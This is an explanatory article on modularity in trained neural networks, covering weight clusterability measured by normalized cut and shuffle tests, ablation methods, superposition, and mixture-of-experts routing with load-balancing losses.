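# Modularity and specialization in trained neural networks, including mixture-of-experts routing

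## What would it mean for a trained network to have modules?

Modularity is the degree to which a neural network divides into parts, called modules, that a person can study, remove or use largely apart from the rest. Engineers deliberately build most machines out of modules, such as a car's gearbox, which a mechanic can take out. Any internal organisation in a neural network is instead a by-product of training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs come out right. Researchers have looked for modules in small image classifiers, networks that learn laboratory tasks and large language models. Mixture-of-experts language models are a special case because their designers divide some of the layers into pieces before training starts.

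### Units, layers and hidden states

A network consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Units sit in layers, each feeding the next, and training changes the weights and biases. The trained network is essentially a long list of connection strengths that one can draw as a graph, with units as dots and weights as thick or thin lines.

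Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which successive layers update. An attention layer moves information between positions, so that the hidden state of "it" can pick up something from a noun several words back. A feed-forward layer works on each token separately: it expands the hidden state into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. Neither kind of layer overwrites the hidden state. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write the update as

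$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and the two other terms are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layer. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of everything the earlier layers have added. That helps analysis, since one can ask what any single component put in. It also gives some reason to doubt that a transformer will have modules, because every component reads from the same vector and writes back to it, and nothing in the design insulates one from another.

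### Why separable parts would help

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) made the classic argument that parts make a complicated system understandable in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible, and illustrated the idea with a building, an example from his earlier work with Albert Ando.

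A building has outer walls that let no heat through. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, which all start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have reached the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on the other rooms' overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

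Treating modules as units greatly reduces the number of interactions a person must track. Ten rooms of ten cubicles contain 4,950 pairs of cubicles. Someone who can treat each room as a unit has only 450 pairs within rooms and 45 pairs of rooms to follow, a tenth as many. A similar reduction could help people understand a network with billions of weights.

Simon also expressed the condition as a table of the rates of heat flow between every two cubicles. If cubicles from the same room are listed next to each other, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is close to zero. If we replace cubicles with neurons and flow rates with weights, the same table describes a network whose weights form clusters.

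Very few conceivable systems have such a table. Simon thought that nature is full of systems that do, but he left open how much this reflects the world and how much it reflects the observer, since a complex system without such structure might largely escape our understanding. A search for modules in a network has the same bias. It will find any separable parts but may leave the rest of the computation undescribed.

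### Four claims under one word

When a researcher writes that a network is modular, the sentence may mean any of the following.

1. The weights form clusters: units fall into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measure this clusterability from the learned weights alone, without running the network on any data, using a score called the normalized cut, or n-cut, which is lower when less of the connection weight crosses group boundaries.
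2. Removing a group harms one ability only, and the others carry on.
3. A group responds to one kind of input, and stays quiet or unchanged for the rest.
4. A group works alone when everything else is gone.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, mainly distinguish structural modularity, which is the claim about weights, from functional modularity. For functional modularity they use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's properties of a mental module, which include domain specificity (it operates on one type of input), separate modifiability (damage to one module spares the others) and information encapsulation (a module has little access to anything outside its own state). The claim that a module can work alone is close to encapsulation but more demanding. It appears in Béna and Goodman's earlier paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to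 functional specialization* (2021), which quotes a definition of modular networks as composable subnetworks that can operate independently. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, similarly want a language model whose subsets are usable by themselves and together make a strong general model.

It is tempting to treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all four. A very small invented network shows why that fails. It has two switches, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1. Lamp $A$ should light when $p$ is on. Lamp $B$ should light when both switches are on. One unit, $a$, drives lamp $A$, and another, $b$, drives lamp $B$:

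$$a = \text{ReLU}(10p - 9), \quad b = \text{ReLU}(10q + a - 10), \quad A = 10a, \quad B = 10b$$

When $p$ is on, $a$ equals 1 and lamp $A$ lights. Lamp $B$ lights only if $b$ reaches 1, which requires $q$ to be on and $a$ to equal 1. The obvious division puts $p$, $a$ and $A$ in one group and $q$, $b$ and $B$ in the other. Four connections of weight 10 lie inside the groups and a single connection of weight 1 crosses between them, so the network is almost perfectly clustered by weight.

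| Claim | Group of $p$, $a$, $A$ | Group of $q$, $b$, $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong connections inside, weak ones out | Yes | Yes |
| Removal harms one ability only | No: both lamps stay dark | Yes: only lamp $B$ fails |
| Responds to one kind of input | Yes: $a$ follows $p$ | No: $b$ depends on both switches |
| Works alone | Yes | No: lamp $B$ never lights |

Weak connections between groups of units do not by themselves guarantee that the groups behave nearly independently. In Simon's building, a weak link has a weak effect because heat flows in proportion to the link. But a neural unit has a threshold, and a small input can push it past that threshold. Trained networks also show that sparse connections don't guarantee independent behaviour. Béna and Goodman trained pairs of densely wired modules with few connections between them and found only weak specialization, even when a standard measure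 of structural modularity was above 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two such modules.

### Ablation

Testing the claims about removal and about working alone requires ablation, which means switching off chosen units and seeing which behaviour suffers. Lesion studies in neurology use the same logic. Recording activity is easier, but it supports only the claim about response. Béna and Goodman illustrate this limit with an example from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which a speedometer needle tracks a car's speed closely but does not move the car.

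If removing one group of units ruins arithmetic but spares grammar, the group may not be specialized for arithmetic, because arithmetic may simply be the more fragile ability. A stricter standard is double dissociation, in which removing one group harms the first ability and spares the second, and removing another group does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses this standard as its test of modularity. The two-lamp network fails the test because removing $b$ spares lamp $A$, but removing $a$ ruins both lamps. Even double dissociation has critics, and Béna and Goodman cite work arguing that studies built on single lesions can mislead about causes. For example, if two groups redundantly do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear unused.

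"Switching off" also needs a definition. Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a body of text. Counterfactual ablation, also called activation patching, replaces it with the value it takes on a contrasting input. In the lamp network, with the four switch settings equally common, the average of $a$ is 0.5. The three methods then do quite different things:

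- With $a$ at zero, lamp $B$ stays dark, which is the wrong answer for only one setting in four.
- With $a$ at its mean, lamp $B$ glows at half strength whenever $q$ is on. The intact network never produces that output.
- With $a$ at its value for the opposite position of $p$, lamp $B$ is wrong whenever $q$ is on, and lamp $A$ is always wrong.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that zero and mean ablation can both push activations outside the network's normal range, so a drop in performance may reflect the unusual values rather than the importance of the ablated neurons. Counterfactual ablation gives each neuron a value it sometimes takes, but feeds the network misleading information. The paper compared all three methods on the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Counterfactual ablation caused the largest drops in accuracy, as expected. Under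 every method, accuracy on a task fell more when the ablated neurons came from the same domain of tasks than when they came from elsewhere. Because this result holds under all three methods, it deserves more trust than one based on zero ablation alone.

Whether an ability looks damaged also depends on how often the test requires it. For example, lamp $B$ still gives the right answer in three settings out of four after zero ablation, because the right answer is usually "dark".

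### Polysemantic units and superposition

All of this assumes that one can sort units into groups. Many units are hard to sort because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe that monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single thing, do occur in image models but seem rare in large language models.

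Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. The theory treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $n$. These features then interfere with each other, so the presence of one makes others look faintly present too.

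*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two numbers store three colours. Red is the vector $(1, 0)$, green is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, three arrows spread evenly around a circle. To read a colour back, one takes the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's arrow. Full red gives 1 for red and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the others, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only red. Red and green together also come back correctly, at half strength. The scheme works as long as no more than two colours are on at once. All three at full strength add up to $(0, 0)$, so white is stored as the same vector as black.

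The whole idea depends on that condition, sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as a pentagon. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits for a simplified version in which every feature is either on or off. With $d$ neurons and $n$ features, the network can recover which features are on, with high probability, when up to the order of $d/\log n$ are active. If recovery must work for every possible combination of active features, even a very well-spaced set of directions can handle only about $\sqrt d$ active features at once. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their toy results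 carries over to real networks.

This makes it hard to divide a network into modules. In the colour example, deleting the second number makes green and blue identical. Deleting the first removes red and lowers the readings for green and blue from 1 to $\tfrac34$. No choice of units puts green and blue in separate modules, because both are stored in the same two numbers. If a language model stores grammar and chemistry this way, no group of neurons holds chemistry alone, and any ablation will have side effects.

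The conclusion does not follow automatically, however. Features that share neurons might all belong to the same ability, in which case each neuron is mixed but the group serves a single ability. The parts might also exist without lining up with individual neurons. For example, a layer without a ReLU could receive two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and hold them as $u = x + y$ and $v = x - y$. The next layer recovers $x$ as half the sum of $u$ and $v$, and $y$ as half their difference. Deleting either unit corrupts both answers. But subtracting the average of $u$ and $v$ from each of them removes $x$ and leaves $y$ intact, and replacing each with the average does the reverse. The two directions therefore show a perfect double dissociation even though every unit is mixed.

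Saha and colleagues looked for such cases in recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, trained on eleven tasks from cognitive neuroscience. They took two tasks that have no computation in common and scored how cleanly each could be disabled without affecting the other. In networks whose units used the smooth, saturating function tanh, ablating whole units gave a score of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of units to tasks raised it only to 0.08. Ablating directions after a learned rotation gave 0.37, and allowing a more general linear map gave 0.47. Networks that used softplus instead of tanh scored 0.59 with whole units, so the choice of activation function affected whether the division ran along neurons. They also report similar separations of content from style in image models and of syntax from meaning in language models. Those tests measured retrieval, such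 as whether images in the same style lie near each other in the style subspace. The results are evidence that the subspaces respond selectively, but the tests did not check whether ablating one would leave the other's function intact.

Finding such directions also has the drawback of requiring labelled examples of the two abilities, whereas researchers can find a module that lines up with neurons without knowing what to look for.

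### The mixture-of-experts layer

A mixture-of-experts model avoids part of this difficulty by dividing its neurons in advance. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer of an ordinary, or dense, transformer with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Designers chose this structure for efficiency, because a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. The model in *EMO*, for example, has 14 billion parameters and uses about one billion per token. Each of its layers has 128 experts, and eight are active for each token.

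The design may also reduce superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that models became more monosemantic as the ratio of active to total experts fell. They used toy models, like those of Elhage and colleagues.

The layer works as follows, in the formulation of Wang and colleagues. A token arrives with hidden state $x$. A small learned map, the router, turns $x$ into one score for each expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total:

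$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, a step called top-$k$ selection, and runs the token through those only. Its output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} p_i\, E_i(x) \;+\; \sum_{j} E^{(s)}_j(x)$$

The second sum is for shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores and have no routing weight. The number of shared experts varies by model and can be zero.

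Suppose a layer has four routed experts, uses two per token, and the router gives one token scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Raising $e$ to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 12.12. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Only the first two experts run. The layer adds 0.61 times the output of the first to 0.22 times the output of the second, plus the output of any shared expert. The two weights add up to 0.83 because the formula does not rescale the probabilities. Herbst and colleagues note that the softmax may instead run over only some of the experts. Over just the two selected experts, the weights would be 0.73 and 0.27.

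Each layer has its own router and its own experts, and the routers make a fresh selection for every token. For any single token, the model therefore runs without most of its experts. This is a weaker property than a module being able to work alone, because the next token may use different experts, and most of the layer may come into play over a paragraph. Every expert also reads from and adds to the whole hidden state, so the neurons are divided into sets but the vector they share is not. Despite their name, the experts in standard models seldom match topics that people would recognise.

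One more ingredient affects how the experts divide the work. An expert that the router does not select gets no training signal from that token. Without some correction, a few experts can come to receive most of the tokens, and hence most of the training, while the rest stay nearly useless. Designers therefore add a load-balancing loss, a penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally:

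$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of routed experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. If the four experts in the layer are used perfectly evenly, each receives half of the tokens at an average probability of 0.25, and the penalty is 2. If every token looked like the one above, the first two experts would receive all the tokens and the penalty would be about 3.3. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the probabilities of the busy experts. A coefficient sets the penalty's weight relative to the main objective, predicting the next token.

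The penalty's formula does not measure what tokens mean. Whether the penalty works against specialization depends largely on the set of tokens over which a designer computes the averages. Over a large and varied batch, a router could send all the chemistry to one group of experts and all the poetry to another and still keep the penalty low. Many implementations average over only a few documents at a time. Wang and colleagues point out that the penalty then pushes the router to spread tokens from the same document across many experts.

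## Do the weights of trained networks form clusters?

Clustering in the weights is the easiest kind of modularity to measure, because it doesn't require choosing test inputs or deciding in advance which abilities to look for. The main evidence comes from image classifiers that one research group studied in 2020 and 2021. Most of those networks are tiny by today's standards, and none processes language, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They did establish the method, and they show how easy it is to misinterpret.

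### From weights to a graph

Filan and colleagues turn networks into graphs, starting with the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which each layer feeds the next. Every neuron becomes a dot, including the input pixels and the final outputs. A line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so weights of 3 and −3 count as equally strong. The graph leaves out biases.

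Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. For these networks, Filan and colleagues use one dot per channel, and the strength of the line between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the piece of filter that connects them. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

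Suppose someone now proposes to divide the dots into $k$ groups, $X_1$ to $X_k$. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its lines, and the volume of a group, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of its members' degrees. If $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the lines that leave group $X_i$, the normalized cut is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

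Each term of the n-cut is the fraction of a group's connection weight that connects it to other groups. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups, $k$, gives the average of these fractions, which is easier to interpret than the raw score and can be compared between divisions into different numbers of groups.

Suppose a network has neurons $a$ and $b$ in one layer and $c$ and $d$ in the next. The weights are 3 for $a$–$c$, 1 for $a$–$d$, 1 for $b$–$c$ and 3 for $b$–$d$, so every neuron has degree 4. Grouping $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$ gives each group a volume of 8. The connections between the groups have a total weight of 2, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5, and a quarter of each group's volume comes from connections to the other group. No other two-way division scores as low. Splitting off $a$ alone gives 4/4 + 4/12, or about 1.33, and separating the two layers gives 2, the worst possible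 score.

### Spectral clustering

One can try every division of four neurons, but not of a thousand. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, and no fast exact method is known for such problems. Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. It first solves an easier problem, in which each neuron has continuous coordinates instead of belonging to one group, and then uses the coordinates to sort the neurons into groups.

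1. Write the line strengths in a table $A$ and the degrees along the diagonal of a table $D$. Compute the normalized Laplacian, $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A)$. Applied to a list of numbers, one per neuron, this matrix returns the difference between each neuron's number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, each neuron's number is close to the average of its neighbours, so strongly connected neurons tend to have similar numbers.
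3. Give each neuron the $k$ numbers it has in those eigenvectors, as coordinates in a $k$-dimensional space.
4. Sort the points into $k$ groups with the k-means algorithm. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

In the four-neuron network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is 1 at every neuron. The next eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector is 1 at $a$ and $c$ and −1 at $b$ and $d$. At $a$, for example, the weighted average of the neighbours' values is (3 × 1 + 1 × −1)/4 = 0.5, which differs from $a$'s own value by 0.5. The two eigenvectors place $a$ and $c$ at (1, 1) and $b$ and $d$ at (1, −1), so k-means easily recovers the two groups.

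Also, no division into $k$ groups can score below the sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues. Here that sum is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the division's score equals it. In larger networks, the result usually scores above the sum and can depend on where k-means starts.

### The shuffle test

A low n-cut may reflect the sizes of a network's weights rather than how training arranged them. If most weights are zero and a few are large, the network may be easy to divide wherever the large weights are. Researchers control for this with a shuffle test. They randomly reorder the weights within each layer of the trained network, cluster the result, and record its n-cut. After many repetitions, they count how many of the shuffled networks are at least as clusterable as the original. If none of 50 is, the probability of doing so well by luck (the p-value) is about 1/51, or 0.02. A network's relative clusterability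 is how clusterable it is compared with its shuffled copies.

The four-neuron network's weights, two 3s and two 1s, can be put back in six ways. Two arrangements put the 3s on separate pairs of neurons, and their best n-cut is 0.5. The other four put both 3s on connections to the same neuron. If that neuron is $a$, the degrees are 6 for $a$, 2 for $b$, and 4 each for $c$ and $d$. The best division still pairs $a$ with one neuron of the other layer. The connections between the two groups have a total weight of 4, and the groups have volumes of 10 and 6, so the n-cut is 4/10 + 4/6, or about 1.07.

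So a third of the shuffles are as clustered as the original network. The original is as clustered as those four weights allow, but the p-value can't fall below a third, so the test can't distinguish its clustering from chance. The problem shrinks quickly as the layers get larger. With three neurons in each layer and three strong weights, 6 of the 84 arrangements put the strong weights on separate pairs, or about 7 per cent. A layer that connects 256 neurons to 256 others has 65,536 weights, and the chance of shuffling them into neat clusters is negligible.

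In a large network, by contrast, an n-cut sums over so many weights that the shuffled copies all score almost the same. A trained network can then have a lower n-cut than every copy by a margin too small to be useful.

### The 2020 study

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), since superseded by the same group's later work, applied the test to MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The networks learned to classify small grey images from three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). After ordinary training, the group pruned the networks by gradually deleting 90 per cent of their weights. They did this because of a hypothesis from biology that pressure to keep connections few makes living systems modular. The group trained ten networks per dataset, divided each into four clusters, and compared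 it with 320 shuffles.

All ten Fashion-MNIST networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, as were seven of the ten MNIST networks. Only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks was, and five of the other nine were less clusterable than all their shuffled versions.

The margins were small even where the test succeeded. The MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 2.00, against 2.04 for their shuffled versions. Dividing by the four clusters gives the share of a typical cluster's weight that connects it to other clusters, which was 50 per cent in the trained networks and 51 per cent in the shuffled ones. For Fashion-MNIST the figures were 47 and 50 per cent. In untrained networks the share was 58 to 61 per cent, but much of the drop from there to the trained figures comes from deleting most of the weights. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

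Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step so that the network can't rely on any single neuron, made a larger difference. With dropout, all ten networks on MNIST, all ten on Fashion-MNIST and nine of ten on CIFAR-10 were more clustered than every shuffle. One would expect dropout to do the opposite, by spreading connections out and blurring any clusters, and the paper doesn't explain the result. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only 42 per cent of test images correctly with or without dropout, so poor accuracy can't be the whole reason they failed this comparison without it.

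### The 2021 study

Filan and colleagues then repeated the work with more kinds of network, using 12 clusters instead of four and usually 50 shuffles. They trained five networks in each condition. For MLPs without extra penalties on the weights, all five MNIST networks and all five Fashion-MNIST networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled versions. This held before and after pruning, and with and without dropout.

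They also tested whether the clusters come from learning or from the mechanics of training, and found that clusters appeared when a network learned something, even arbitrary labels. They first generated 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the MLPs could not learn. The pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles, and unpruned networks were still only as clusterable as untrained ones after 1,000 passes through the data. When they cut the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles.

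Pruning explains only part of the structure. In a stricter version of the shuffle test, Filan and colleagues shuffled the surviving weights only among the surviving connections, so each copy kept the trained network's wiring. These copies were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones, which suggests that pruning's choice of which connections to remove made the networks more clusterable. The trained networks were more clusterable still, so the size of the weight on each remaining connection matters too.

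Results for four, seven and ten clusters agreed with those for 12, but with two clusters, none of the 40 pruned MLPs passed the test. One possible reason is that the best-scoring way to divide a deep network in two is to separate the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight between one layer and the next, so that division scores exactly the same in every copy.

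#### Tasks with separable parts

If clusters arise because different parts of a network compute different things, training on a task made of two independent subtasks should produce more of them. Filan and colleagues built "halves" datasets to test this, in which each image contains two pictures squeezed side by side. In the "same" version, both pictures belong to one class, and the network must identify it. In the "diff" version, the classes are unrelated, and the network must add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. A sensible way to do the "diff" task would be to process each half separately and combine the results at the end.

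On MNIST, the prediction held. The pruned "diff" networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, while the "same" networks averaged 8.92, only slightly below their shuffles' 9.04. On Fashion-MNIST, the two versions hardly differed. The n-cut was 0.41 lower than the shuffles' for the "diff" networks and 0.35 lower for the "same" networks, and the "diff" networks were less clusterable in absolute terms. The "diff" task is also much harder (72 per cent test accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, against about 94 for the "same" task), so difficulty may account for some of the effect.

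Convolutional networks treat all positions in an image alike, so for them the group put the two pictures in separate colour channels. On these "stack" datasets, "diff" networks were again somewhat more clusterable than "same" networks, but most still failed the shuffle test. In the best condition, unpruned Fashion-MNIST, three of five networks passed. After pruning, no networks passed on either dataset.

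Two further tasks gave different results. In the first, an MLP received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to output 512 polynomials built from the same few products, such as $x^2y$. It could compute each product once and reuse it, and the networks were strongly clusterable, at 8.01 after pruning against 9.30 for shuffles. In the second, the group mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. Clusterability on the mixture fell between the values for the two datasets alone, though it should have exceeded both if separate regions handled separate kinds of input. In these experiments, clusters in the weights seem to follow intermediate results that a network can compute separately, more than kinds of input.

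#### Convolutional networks

The results for convolutional networks were much less consistent. Small ones, with three layers of 64 channels, mostly failed the shuffle test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and none of the 40 pruned networks passed. Only the unpruned networks trained with an $L_2$ penalty, which discourages large weights by adding their squares to the loss, passed reliably.

Larger VGG-type networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave the clearest negative result. Filan and colleagues trained 25 without pruning, under five training schemes, and only one was more clustered than copies of itself with shuffled weights. With pruning and dropout, all five networks passed this test, and with an $L_2$ penalty as well, four of five did. Pruning, unlike dropout, isn't standard practice, so the negative result applies to the networks people normally train.

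Six public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did pass when the group compared each with 100 shuffles. Five beat all 100, and the sixth, Inception-V3, beat 99. But the sample contains only one copy of each network, and the margins vary widely. The table shows some of the 2021 results, converted to the average share of weight that leaves a cluster.

| Network | Weight leaving, trained | Weight leaving, shuffled | Passed the shuffle test |
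|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, unpruned | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, pruned, dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST, pruned | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, unpruned | 68% | 32% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, pruned, dropout | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 65% | 68% | Yes |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% | Yes |
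| Inception-V3 on ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% | Beat 99 of 100 |

### When a low n-cut is misleading

The unpruned VGG networks stand out for being much less clusterable than their shuffles. The four-neuron example suggests why. If a network has a few very large weights and training concentrates them on the same channels, those channels link the whole network together. Shuffling scatters the large weights into isolated strong pairs, which are easy to separate. A network can therefore fail the test because it has strong hubs, even though hubs are also a kind of structure.

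Near-zero n-cuts are a more serious problem. Filan and colleagues sometimes got them from MLPs with an $L_2$ penalty, and traced them to extremely unbalanced clusters, in which small groups of neurons had lost nearly all their connections to the rest. For example, if eleven pairs of neurons are each connected only within the pair, and a twelfth cluster contains the rest of the network, no weight crosses any boundary. The n-cut is then 0, the best possible score, even though the working part of the network is undivided. Filan and colleagues retrained such networks until the n-cut rose well above zero. This was reasonable, but it depended on their noticing the problem, and it means that they selected the $L_2$ results to some degree.

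### More clustered than chance, but not separable

*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary et al., 2025) seems to contradict all this. It reports that networks trained in the ordinary way form "highly enmeshed" clusters. An earlier version, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), calls pretrained models "highly unclusterable".

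Their measure is the share of squared weight in a layer that stays inside clusters, so a higher share means stronger clustering. For a layer with no structure, divided into $k$ equal clusters, it would be about $1/k$. With two clusters, the share was 0.6 in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 in Pythia-70m, a small language model, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, the share was 0.24 with four clusters and 0.12 with eight, slightly below the chance levels of 0.25 and 0.125.

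Squaring the weights gives higher scores to structures that depend on a few strong weights. In the four-neuron network, the clusters contain 75 per cent of the weight but 90 per cent of the squared weight. A score of 0.6 is therefore poor on the measure that uses squared weights.

However, a score below chance ($1/k$) shows that the algorithm missed the best division into $k$ clusters, since the best division can't do worse than the average random one. The published procedure runs k-means separately on a layer's inputs and outputs, and lists no step for pairing the two sets of clusters. If the pairing was arbitrary, a score near chance would be weak evidence about Pythia. The two-cluster results are better evidence of enmeshment than the rest.

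The two groups' findings are compatible because they measured different things. Filan and colleagues compare a network with shuffled copies of itself, while Golechha and colleagues measure how much weight crosses the cluster boundaries. ResNet-50 is more clustered than all of its shuffled copies by dozens of standard deviations, but it keeps only half a percentage point more weight inside its clusters than they do. In Inception-V3, less than a quarter of the weight leaves its cluster, but the shuffled copies are nearly as well separated, so almost all of the separation comes from the architecture. Pruned MLPs trained with dropout are much more clustered than their shuffled copies, but 70 per cent of a typical cluster's weight still goes outside it, so studying one of those clusters alone would mean ignoring most of its connections.

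For interpretability, the absolute crossing weight matters more than the result of the shuffle test. The test shows that training arranged the weights in a way chance would not, but none of the ordinary networks in either group's experiments comes close to Simon's nearly decomposable systems. Training methods that reward clusters can lower the crossing weight much further.

### What the weights leave out

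All these measurements concern clusters of connections, and they don't establish that a cluster performs a distinct function. They also describe the connections incompletely.

The n-cut is computed from the weights alone, without the data. The corner pixels of an MNIST image are black in every picture, so they send nothing into the network, but the weights attached to them still count. Similarly, a strong connection between two clusters counts for more than a weak one, even if the strong one carries a signal once in a million inputs and the weak one carries a signal every time. The n-cut also leaves out activations, including the thresholds that let a weak connection decide whether a lamp lights in the previous section's example. And because the graph uses absolute values, two large weights whose effects cancel look like two strong influences.

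The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For example, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 become 20 and 0.2. In the graph, the original neuron is connected equally strongly to both neighbours, while the rescaled one is connected 100 times more strongly to the neuron before it. Networks that compute the same function can therefore have different n-cuts. When Filan and colleagues trained networks for clusterability, they fixed the scale of each neuron's incoming weights, since training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut by rescaling alone.

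### Graphs of language models

A transformer needs a different kind of graph, because its components communicate across layers mostly through the shared hidden state rather than direct connections. Many recent studies avoid the problem by building graphs from activity. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) connect units whose activations rise and fall together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) connects neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. Other graphs use attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each have their own rule for which earlier tokens to draw on. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far graphs of these heads divide into communities in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma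 3.

The closest successor to the image-network studies is by Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, who uses weights almost exclusively. If $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes to the hidden state, and $R$ the matrix with which a later one reads from it, the strength of their link is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the later component reads mainly the directions that the earlier one writes. For two single neurons it reduces to the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a neuron that writes along $(1, 0)$ and one that reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a link of 0.6. Multiplying either matrix by a constant changes nothing, which removes the scaling problem.

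Instead of using shuffles, Wang calculates the link expected if one component's directions were rotated at random. The average of $C^2$ would then be exactly 1 divided by the width of the hidden state. Untrained models match this average. In seven trained models, from GPT-2 small to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations away from it. Some of these pairs are more aligned than expected by chance, and others are less aligned. The lower alignment develops later in training than the higher alignment.

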